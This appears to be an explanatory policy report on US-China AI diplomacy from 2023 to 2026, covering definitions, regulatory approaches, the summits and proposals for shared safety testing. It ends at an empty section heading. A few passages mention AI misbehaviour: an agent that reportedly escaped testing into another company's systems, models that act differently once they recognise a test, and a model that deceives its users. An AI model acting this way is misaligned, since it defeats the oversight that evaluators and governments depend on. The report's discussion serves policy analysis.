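# Can the United States and China coordinate AI regulation, and would it cover everyday AI as well as AGI?

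## The systems and the kinds of agreement in question

The United States and China have the two largest AI industries, and their governments are discussing whether to manage some of the technology's risks together. They held a first round of formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, let the talks lapse, and agreed in May 2026 to resume them. Can two governments that treat each other as rivals in AI agree on rules for it? If they can, would the rules cover only the few very powerful systems that worry security officials, or also the ordinary software that sorts job applications and helps pupils with homework?

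### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms make them. One example is Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the US and Chinese agencies involved, US officials thought the model so sensitive that they issued an order under export law barring foreign nationals from using it.

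An earlier definition, from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), is based on danger instead of rank. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A model that led the field two years ago no longer counts as frontier by rank, but it still counts by danger if it could help someone build a weapon. American policy now leans towards the definition based on danger. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies set a benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified, which would make it awkward to write into an agreement with Beijing.

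Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, so two experts can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI. A law can avoid this problem by regulating research according to its aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers research meant to produce reasoning at least on a par with typical human cognition, whether or not the research succeeds.

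Superintelligence, in its older sense, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Nobody has shown such a system to exist. Since September 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese statement does not support that claim. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American statement as announcing a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese statement as announcing one for "AI incidents". The American term does not settle the channel's scope, because in the older sense it would cover no system shown to exist, while in the White House's sense it would cover even a faulty school chatbot.

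Everyday AI is AI in routine use, whatever model it runs on. It includes systems that screen job applicants, flag benefit fraud, process insurance claims, recommend videos, tutor pupils or chat with customers. Many of these systems are narrow, meaning they can do only one task.

Many others run on general-purpose models, and for these the line between frontier and everyday AI breaks down. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, defines a general-purpose model partly as one that others can build into a variety of downstream systems. The same model can power a school's tutor, a benefits office's fraud checks and a criminal's attack on a hospital network. A model can also matter without being able to cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies rely on. If someone tampers with its training data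 or finds a way around its safeguards, many ordinary systems could fail at once.

### Rules on the model, the use or the organisation

Anyone who wants to regulate "frontier models" must first say which models those are. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the phrase has no self-evident meaning and that laws which leave technical terms vague often fail. A rule can also apply to a use of AI, or to the organisation behind a model, instead of to the model itself.

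Suppose a developer trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it. A national retail chain uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool gives people lower rankings for gaps in their work history, so a well-qualified woman returning from parental leave never gets an interview.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed duties based on the model itself. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training compute, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Developers of these models would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning events such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed the bill. It would have placed duties on the developer in the example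 but not on the retail chain, and a missed interview falls far short of a critical harm.

The bill's threshold also became outdated immediately. It relied on training compute, which is a fair proxy for danger only while capability comes mainly from training. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better the longer it could "think" about a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

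A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have regulated AI according to its use. Legislators considered it until March 2025, and a dozen or more other states had similar proposals. It would have required developers, distributors and all but small corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking, insurance and education, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill would have covered the retail chain whether its ranking tool ran on a frontier model or a simple scoring program.

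The bill's broad reach was also a weakness. It counted any step with a material effect as a "decision". Two authors who oppose this style of regulation for frontier AI read this to mean that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment of the platform's algorithm. Tighter drafting could have fixed that, but their other objection is harder to fix that way. If a model has learned during training to deceive its users, the retail chain is unlikely to notice, and a duty placed on the chain comes too late.

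Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rule to the organisation. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products, unlike drugs, change too fast for a regulator to approve one by one. The company's duties would then cover matters unrelated to any single model, such as guarding secret algorithms, vetting staff and controlling systems it uses only in-house. The developer in the example would be covered even if the ranking tool ran on its smallest model. The retail chain would not be, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave narrow systems such as claims processing to other laws. Mixed designs are also possible, in which a powerful model triggers the rule but the duties cover everything its maker does.

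Only the rule on use, of these three, would have directly protected the job applicant. Rules on models or developers can still help her indirectly, since a fault that the developer must correct disappears from every tool built on the model. But someone has to consider the fault worth correcting, and a law written around mass casualties gives no reason to. The United States and China would also have to choose whether an agreement between them should regulate models, developers or uses.

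### From talks to treaties

Talks are the lightest form of coordination because they oblige a state only to attend. That includes the official US-China dialogue, whose stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between experts without official authority Track 2. Track 1.5 meetings fall in between. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one in Beijing in August that brought Chinese agencies and think tanks together with American participants.

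An incident channel is a direct line by which one government warns the other of a serious event involving AI. Both governments also commit to keeping the line working and answering it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, wants each government to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That ability would not in itself require either side to send a warning. In September Berkowitz could not say which incidents would qualify, and in mid-November the public statements still did not cover who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

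The next kind of agreement is a set of non-binding principles, in which states declare what they intend to do. Both countries signed one in 2026, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Leaders can also reach an understanding without a detailed text. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state that goes back on such a commitment breaks no law, but non-binding instruments can carry significant moral and political pressure to comply, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress.

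Technical standards are agreed ways of measuring, testing or building something. They are usually voluntary, but when a law, a regulator or a large customer requires them, they can constrain behavior more than a declaration does. For AI, a shared standard might specify how a laboratory tests whether a model can design a pathogen, so that results from Shanghai and Washington are comparable. The two governments are still some way from such a standard, though The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists sharing test methods among the aims of the new dialogue.

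A binding treaty creates legal duties between states. Under the US regulations published in the eCFR, an agreement is binding only if the parties intend to be legally bound and not merely to make a political statement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September the two governments promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Documents with that title often have no legal force, but they can be binding if the parties intend them to be. A binding treaty could require little, such as sharing test results, while a non-binding text could contain a sweeping promise to stop building certain systems.

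### Who can commit each country

In the United States, the president negotiates international agreements, and who else must consent depends on the form of the agreement. Under U.S. law, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which can attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law but does not need that vote, though some rest on ordinary legislation. The president can enter a non-binding instrument without a Senate vote or legislation, but the State Department must now send the more significant ones to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* explains.

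Agreements that are easier to conclude have less effect on domestic law. A treaty that takes effect without further legislation ranks with federal statutes and above state law. Other treaty provisions bind the country internationally, but US courts cannot enforce them until Congress acts. A non-binding instrument changes no domestic law. These differences matter because the states pass their own AI laws. By August 2026 three of them had frontier safety laws, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), while Congress was still considering its own. A non-binding agreement made by the president in Shenzhen would leave those state laws unchanged.

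A further difficulty is that expertise and influence are split between federal agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other agency but cannot block a release. The June order lets agencies examine a covered model for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. But ARI wrote that by August the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. Both accounts may be accurate, since few companies would want to defy even a voluntary review. Bessent's Treasury has influence with the president but little background in AI.

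The Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping has the final say in China. The legislature's standing committee formally approves important treaties, but it does not set policy against the Party. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad and led its side in the 2024 talks, with support from other ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It cannot give orders to the bodies that govern AI at home. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which answers to a Party commission, approves generative AI services before the public may use them. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Commerce Ministry handles export controls. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing expected to spend a month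 on internal consultations about which ministries to include in its delegation.

In both the United States and China, the people who can test a model are not the people who can commit the government, a weakness Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap." This obstacle grows with the scope of a deal. A warning line for dangerous frontier models needs a few security and technical bodies on each side. Common rules for AI in hiring or schools would also involve Congress and the states in the United States, and more ministries in China.

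### Five positions

Proposals for what the two governments should do fall into five broad positions.

- Cooperate only on dangers that both countries share, and compete on the rest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from Tsinghua University for practical cooperation of this sort.
- Conclude a binding treaty that limits the most powerful systems, on the view that warnings and shared tests would not stop a race to build them.
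- Compete without international limits, a view close to the one Trump took in Shenzhen, where he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
- Build one worldwide framework for all AI, preferably through the United Nations, which the Chinese government wants at the centre of global rules.
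- Start with the AI already in use, because it is already making mistakes about people's jobs, benefits and schooling.

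## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

Since November 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a line for reporting incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They usually publish separate summaries of what their leaders agreed rather than a joint document, and the summaries often differ on the scope of a commitment.

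### From Woodside to Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of "advanced AI systems". The Chinese government listed only a dialogue on AI, so the two sides differed over scope from the start. In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced that a first session would go ahead, as VOV World, Vietnam's state broadcaster, reported.

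That session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, who wanted to discuss how advanced systems could go wrong. China sent diplomats, whose main concern was American export controls. The American experts had no power to lift those controls, and the Chinese diplomats could say little about testing models. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported that both governments called the meeting constructive. They announced no agreement, but the meeting did open a channel for communication, as Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies told the newspaper.

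In August 2024 Wang met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time that China's press release indicated a second round of AI talks would follow, but that round did not take place under Biden.

The two presidents reached one substantive agreement, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but both governments included the point in their published summaries, so neither can easily deny having accepted it. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The talks may well have helped, but they took place six months earlier, and Sullivan's visit came in between.

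The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces can use AI at many points before that decision, for example to detect missiles or pass on warnings. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would not have violated the statement. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whose views the newsletter summarizes, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on "red lines" within those systems and then bring in Britain, France and Russia. Neither government has announced any such red lines.

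### More than two years without a session

After Biden left office in January 2025, the AI talks stayed dormant for the first year and a half of Trump's second term. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers let so much time pass while incidents involving frontier systems were increasing.

The change of president partly explains the gap. Another cause is the split between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes in both capitals. When nobody below the leaders is responsible for a subject, a dialogue the leaders have endorsed can still come to nothing, as the second round promised in August 2024 did.

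At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the US and Chinese governments to revive their official AI talks. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. He gave no agenda, date or list of participants.

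The American side was slower to put the agreement in writing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet published on 17 May, described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the countries. But when Guo spoke two days later, the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue, so for some time the only official text was Chinese. Geopolitechs could find only informal confirmation from Trump and Bessent.

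Bessent nevertheless called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. This agenda concerns frontier AI and would leave out a biased hiring tool or an unreliable tutoring program. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a looser agenda, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Some Chinese scholars proposed broader talks. Sun, who was not speaking for his government, included deepfakes and the effect of AI on employment in his list of possible topics, which would have brought the talks much closer to everyday AI.

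Bessent also said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relying on Reuters, reported that officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington but had not set the dates.

### The New York talks, 20 September 2026

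The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place in New York, during a round of trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

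This was a change from 2024, when the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The trade negotiators meet often and have direct access to both presidents, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks too. The technical agencies may also find it harder to take part.

The Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the round had produced consensus on several points, including tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. He reported no separate result on AI. But Berkowitz writes that Bessent had focused on creating an incident channel, and five days later the two governments announced one.

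### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, during a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had more reason to cooperate, and that they should jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported these remarks in a Chinese-language article, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”*.

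The White House published the American version of the commitments late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list followed on the 26th, with AI as the seventh item, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. The table compares the passages on AI. Its American wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, except for the sentence on terminology, which comes from Sputnik.

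| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
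| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Nothing |
| Definition of SI or AI | None published | None published |

Apart from the terminology, the two passages are so alike that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that the negotiators counted the New York talks as the first.

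The planned military memorandum on crisis communications appears after the eight numbered items in the Chinese document, in a sentence that does not mention AI. A communication line between the two armed forces could still help if an automated system malfunctioned, but only the memorandum's text would show whether it covers that case.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported analysts' view that the summit had produced no major breakthrough but had created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. In ABC News' report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an attempt to keep the relationship stable beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy.

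### Does "SI" mean the same as "AI"?

The American text appears to use SI as a new name for AI, which would give it the same very wide scope as the Chinese text. Trump adopted the term after posting on social media that he disliked the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House also presented the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", and a replacement name ought to cover the same technology. If SI kept its older meaning, the American text would be far narrower than the Chinese one, and the two governments would have agreed to different things.

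Beijing has not adopted the term "superintelligence" for its own use. Three days after the Chinese list appeared, the Foreign Ministry was still speaking of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November, the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting used the Chinese word for superintelligence when reporting Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI when reporting Xi's. Chinese officials seem willing to attribute the word to Trump, but not to accept the American claim that both leaders agreed on it.

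The missing definition of SI could still cause disputes. If thousands of American shops ran a Chinese customer-service model and it leaked their customers' card details, this would plainly be an AI incident under the Chinese text. An American official who takes SI to mean AI would agree. A later official who takes it to mean superintelligence could reply that a shop's chatbot is nowhere near that, and neither text would settle the disagreement.

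Officials' priorities will probably matter more than which noun the governments use. In November Bessent described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other to "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times. Neither September passage includes the word "serious", and that limit would exclude most failures of everyday AI whichever noun they used. For example, the Treasury Secretary would probably not contact Beijing about a program that wrongly stopped one family's benefits, however serious that was for the family.

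The Chinese wording is broader, but that doesn't prove Beijing wants to discuss hiring software. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another scholar in the newsletter's survey, argued for limiting cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control over autonomous systems. She warned against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security questions. A Chinese official who shares her worry would want to keep everyday AI out of these talks.

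The September texts therefore allow the two governments to discuss everyday AI but do not commit them to it. Either side could best justify raising the subject by citing the phrase "risks and benefits", because many of AI's benefits come from ordinary uses in medicine, education and business.

### The November session

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what the administration expected from the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. These were only the US government's expectations, and Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. The expectations again concerned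 advanced models, so everyday AI would benefit only indirectly.

Bessent said the Shenzhen summit the following week would "advance" the dialogue. That wording leaves unclear whether officials would hold a separate session, as the September texts implied, or whether the presidents' conversation would count as the promised exchange.

By the end of November, there was no public sign that the two governments had held the separate AI session they had promised, though officials may have met privately. On 19 November, the Chinese Commerce Ministry reported that officials had held the first session of the new Board of Trade by video six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The ministry had also publicized the AI talks in New York, so it would have had little reason not to announce a second round.

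### The Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. The fullest official account is a Chinese one, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. According to the same account, Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan could later include commitments on AI, but the Chinese account names none.

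The source for the agreement on military decisions is an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried. He ruled out major operations without a human and said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He listed the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

No Chinese text from the meeting confirms this. Yang and Wang mention no agreement about military decisions, and neither does the shorter English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it, because Xi had said much the same about AI in general at the White House in September. No White House fact sheet on Shenzhen has been found like those of May and September, so the claim rests on Bessent's interview.

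The evidence that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement, but the phrase appears in neither Chinese account. The article also reports Trump saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, which is at least consistent with the official texts, since they don't define it either.

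Even if Beijing accepts Bessent's account in full, his wording is loose. He spoke once of "any" military decision and once of "major" operations. The first would cover an automated gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, where a person may have no time to intervene, while the second probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may not be in control. Udinmwen (2026) observed on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

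The understanding would cover far more military activity than the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the Lima statement is stronger, because both governments published the same commitment. If the Chinese government were to repeat Bessent's point after the Miami summit in December, the evidence for the two would be similarly strong.

### The commitments compared

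The table covers the commitments from the two countries' official talks. It omits the Carolina Principles, which both countries also signed in 2026. None of the published wording shows an intention to be legally bound.

| Commitment | Text | Legal force | Does it reach everyday AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI (Woodside, November 2023) | Separate summaries from each government | Non-binding | Possibly under the Chinese wording; the American wording pointed to advanced systems |
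| Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | The same point in both governments' summaries | Non-binding | No |
| Open a new government dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Chinese Foreign Ministry announcement; informal American confirmation | Non-binding | Not excluded, but Bessent described an agenda about powerful models |
| Exchange views in an SI or AI Dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Two parallel texts with different terms | Non-binding | Either side could raise it; neither has to |
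| Set up a channel for SI or AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Two parallel texts with different terms | Non-binding | On paper, if SI means AI; hardly at all if only "serious" incidents count |
| Conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication (Washington, September 2026) | Promise in the Chinese text | The promise is non-binding; the memorandum's force would depend on its terms | No; the promise does not mention AI |
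| Exchange good practice on testing advanced models (November 2026) | Bessent's speech | None; one government's expectation | Indirectly, through products built on those models |
| Keep AI under human control (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Xi's words in the Chinese account | None; one leader's statement | The words are broad enough, but they create no duty |
| Involve humans in major military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent's interview; no Chinese confirmation | Non-binding at most | No |

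## The case for cooperating only on dangers both countries share

Supporters of narrow cooperation assume that the United States and China will remain rivals. They want the two governments to cooperate only on dangers that threaten both countries and that neither can contain alone. A model that can find weaknesses in banking software is such a danger, because criminals can use it against banks anywhere. As Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, this is true whether the model comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen.

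The argument depends on mutual interest rather than trust. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run Track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019, through some very bad periods in the relationship between the two countries. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says explicitly that mutual interest, not mutual trust, kept the talks going. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) argues that rivalry itself gives both governments a reason to cooperate, because the harder each country tries to protect itself by getting ahead in technology, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails.

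Xiao cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent (a model that can carry out tasks by itself) reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The case shows how closely the two countries' AI industries are connected. It is weaker evidence for an agreement between governments, because anyone can download an open-weight model without the Chinese government's permission.

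### Which dangers count as shared

Xiao borrows three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. She summarizes them as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks, including effects on employment.

Xiao considers misuse the most promising place to start. The governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled hacking. They could also work together against terrorists, fraudsters and makers of deepfakes. Bessent chose much the same subject in May when he spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a Fudan University centre, says this choice moved the talks away from direct military and intelligence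 rivalry and towards a threat both sides could agree on. But Bessent's proposal left out hacking by the two states themselves, which Xiao's lists could cover.

Experts disagree about which kind of misuse to discuss first. Xiao names cyberattacks and biological weapons. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to work on, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread, while Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes cyberattacks a contentious subject. American officials have relevant experience. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but in a Top Secret setting, which limits what they could show Chinese colleagues.

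Malfunctions matter most where one government could mistake them for an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the phrase for very different amounts of automation. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun proposes extending the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, which Track 2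 experts would begin to identify.

Jiang's protections would extend to hospitals and banks, where people often encounter everyday AI. But they would guard only against attacks, not against errors in those institutions' own software.

### What each side would leave out

Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. He thinks Washington should refuse such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and he considers a grand bargain to end the competition unrealistic and undesirable. Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, help explain why a trade should be unnecessary. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they argue that if both governments believe they benefit from a safety measure, neither has a reason to make it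 conditional on other demands.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further and propose skipping negotiation. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they find and reduce a short list of risks. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other. They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and see the Lima statement as an example of it. Each president already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to announce that position.

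MacCarthy and Schonander would keep two topics out of these talks: export controls and Chinese access to restricted American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company has already refused to give a Chinese think tank. They would not press China to restrict its open-weight models, though experts could discuss how to make such models safer. They also don't want the talks to aim at shared norms.

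Parallel action can spread good ideas, but it cannot get a government to adopt a precaution that is worthwhile only if its rival adopts it too. Delaying the release of a powerful model is one such precaution, and supporters of a treaty care most about this kind.

Cai sets three conditions of her own: reciprocity, boundaries and openness. Reciprocity means one country must not write the standards while the other submits to inspection. She writes that China could agree on common terms for risks and exchange testing methods, but could not treat one country's test results as an international standard. She also rules out "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters. Setting boundaries means limiting cooperation to high-risk matters. Openness means developing countries should help shape the rules and share in the benefits.

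These conditions fit the American proposals quite well, since MacCarthy and Schonander don't want audits either. They fit the Trump administration's language less well. According to the Fudan researchers, Bessent said in May that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", which a Chinese official could hardly call reciprocal.

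Chips are the other likely source of trouble. The American authors think the governments can discuss safety while fighting over chips. The Fudan researchers call the chip trade the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity in the AI talks, which suggests that at least some people in Beijing will judge the talks by it. Xiao asks only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. The US government instead tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting.

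### Exchanging test methods

Singer compares testing an AI model to crash-testing a car. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a model can change after release as its developer updates it and users discover new things it can do, and there are few agreed tests. He would therefore begin with methods, such as how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem.

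Singer also says the two sides should not explain the prompts they use to try to extract sensitive data from a model, or share specialist knowledge fed into models in fields such as biology, where it could help someone cause harm. Government officials may not always recognise such details, so he wants American developers to advise them, and officials to bear in mind that the companies have their own interests.

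*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) offers a more systematic way to draw this line. Bucknall and co-authors consider whether joint work in each research area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols and research into verification methods may be suitable for cooperation.

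If American and Chinese laboratories wanted to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, they could agree on how many attempts testers should make, how to record the answers and who should check them. That would reveal almost nothing about any particular model. Exchanging the questions would be riskier, since good questions show which knowledge a weapon-maker lacks. Exchanging the full results would show each government what the other country's models can do. If the laboratories ran the tests on shared computers, one might also tamper with the other's work.

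Some evidence suggests that technical talks would now be worthwhile. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. At an October Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested two harder problems for joint discussion: some models may behave differently once they recognise a test, and developers need test environments that capable models cannot escape. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that the governments had the data for arms control and thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

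It is less clear which officials would meet. China has no close equivalent of the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that runs no tests itself, though several members do. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being, according to Asia Society.

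### How an incident channel would work

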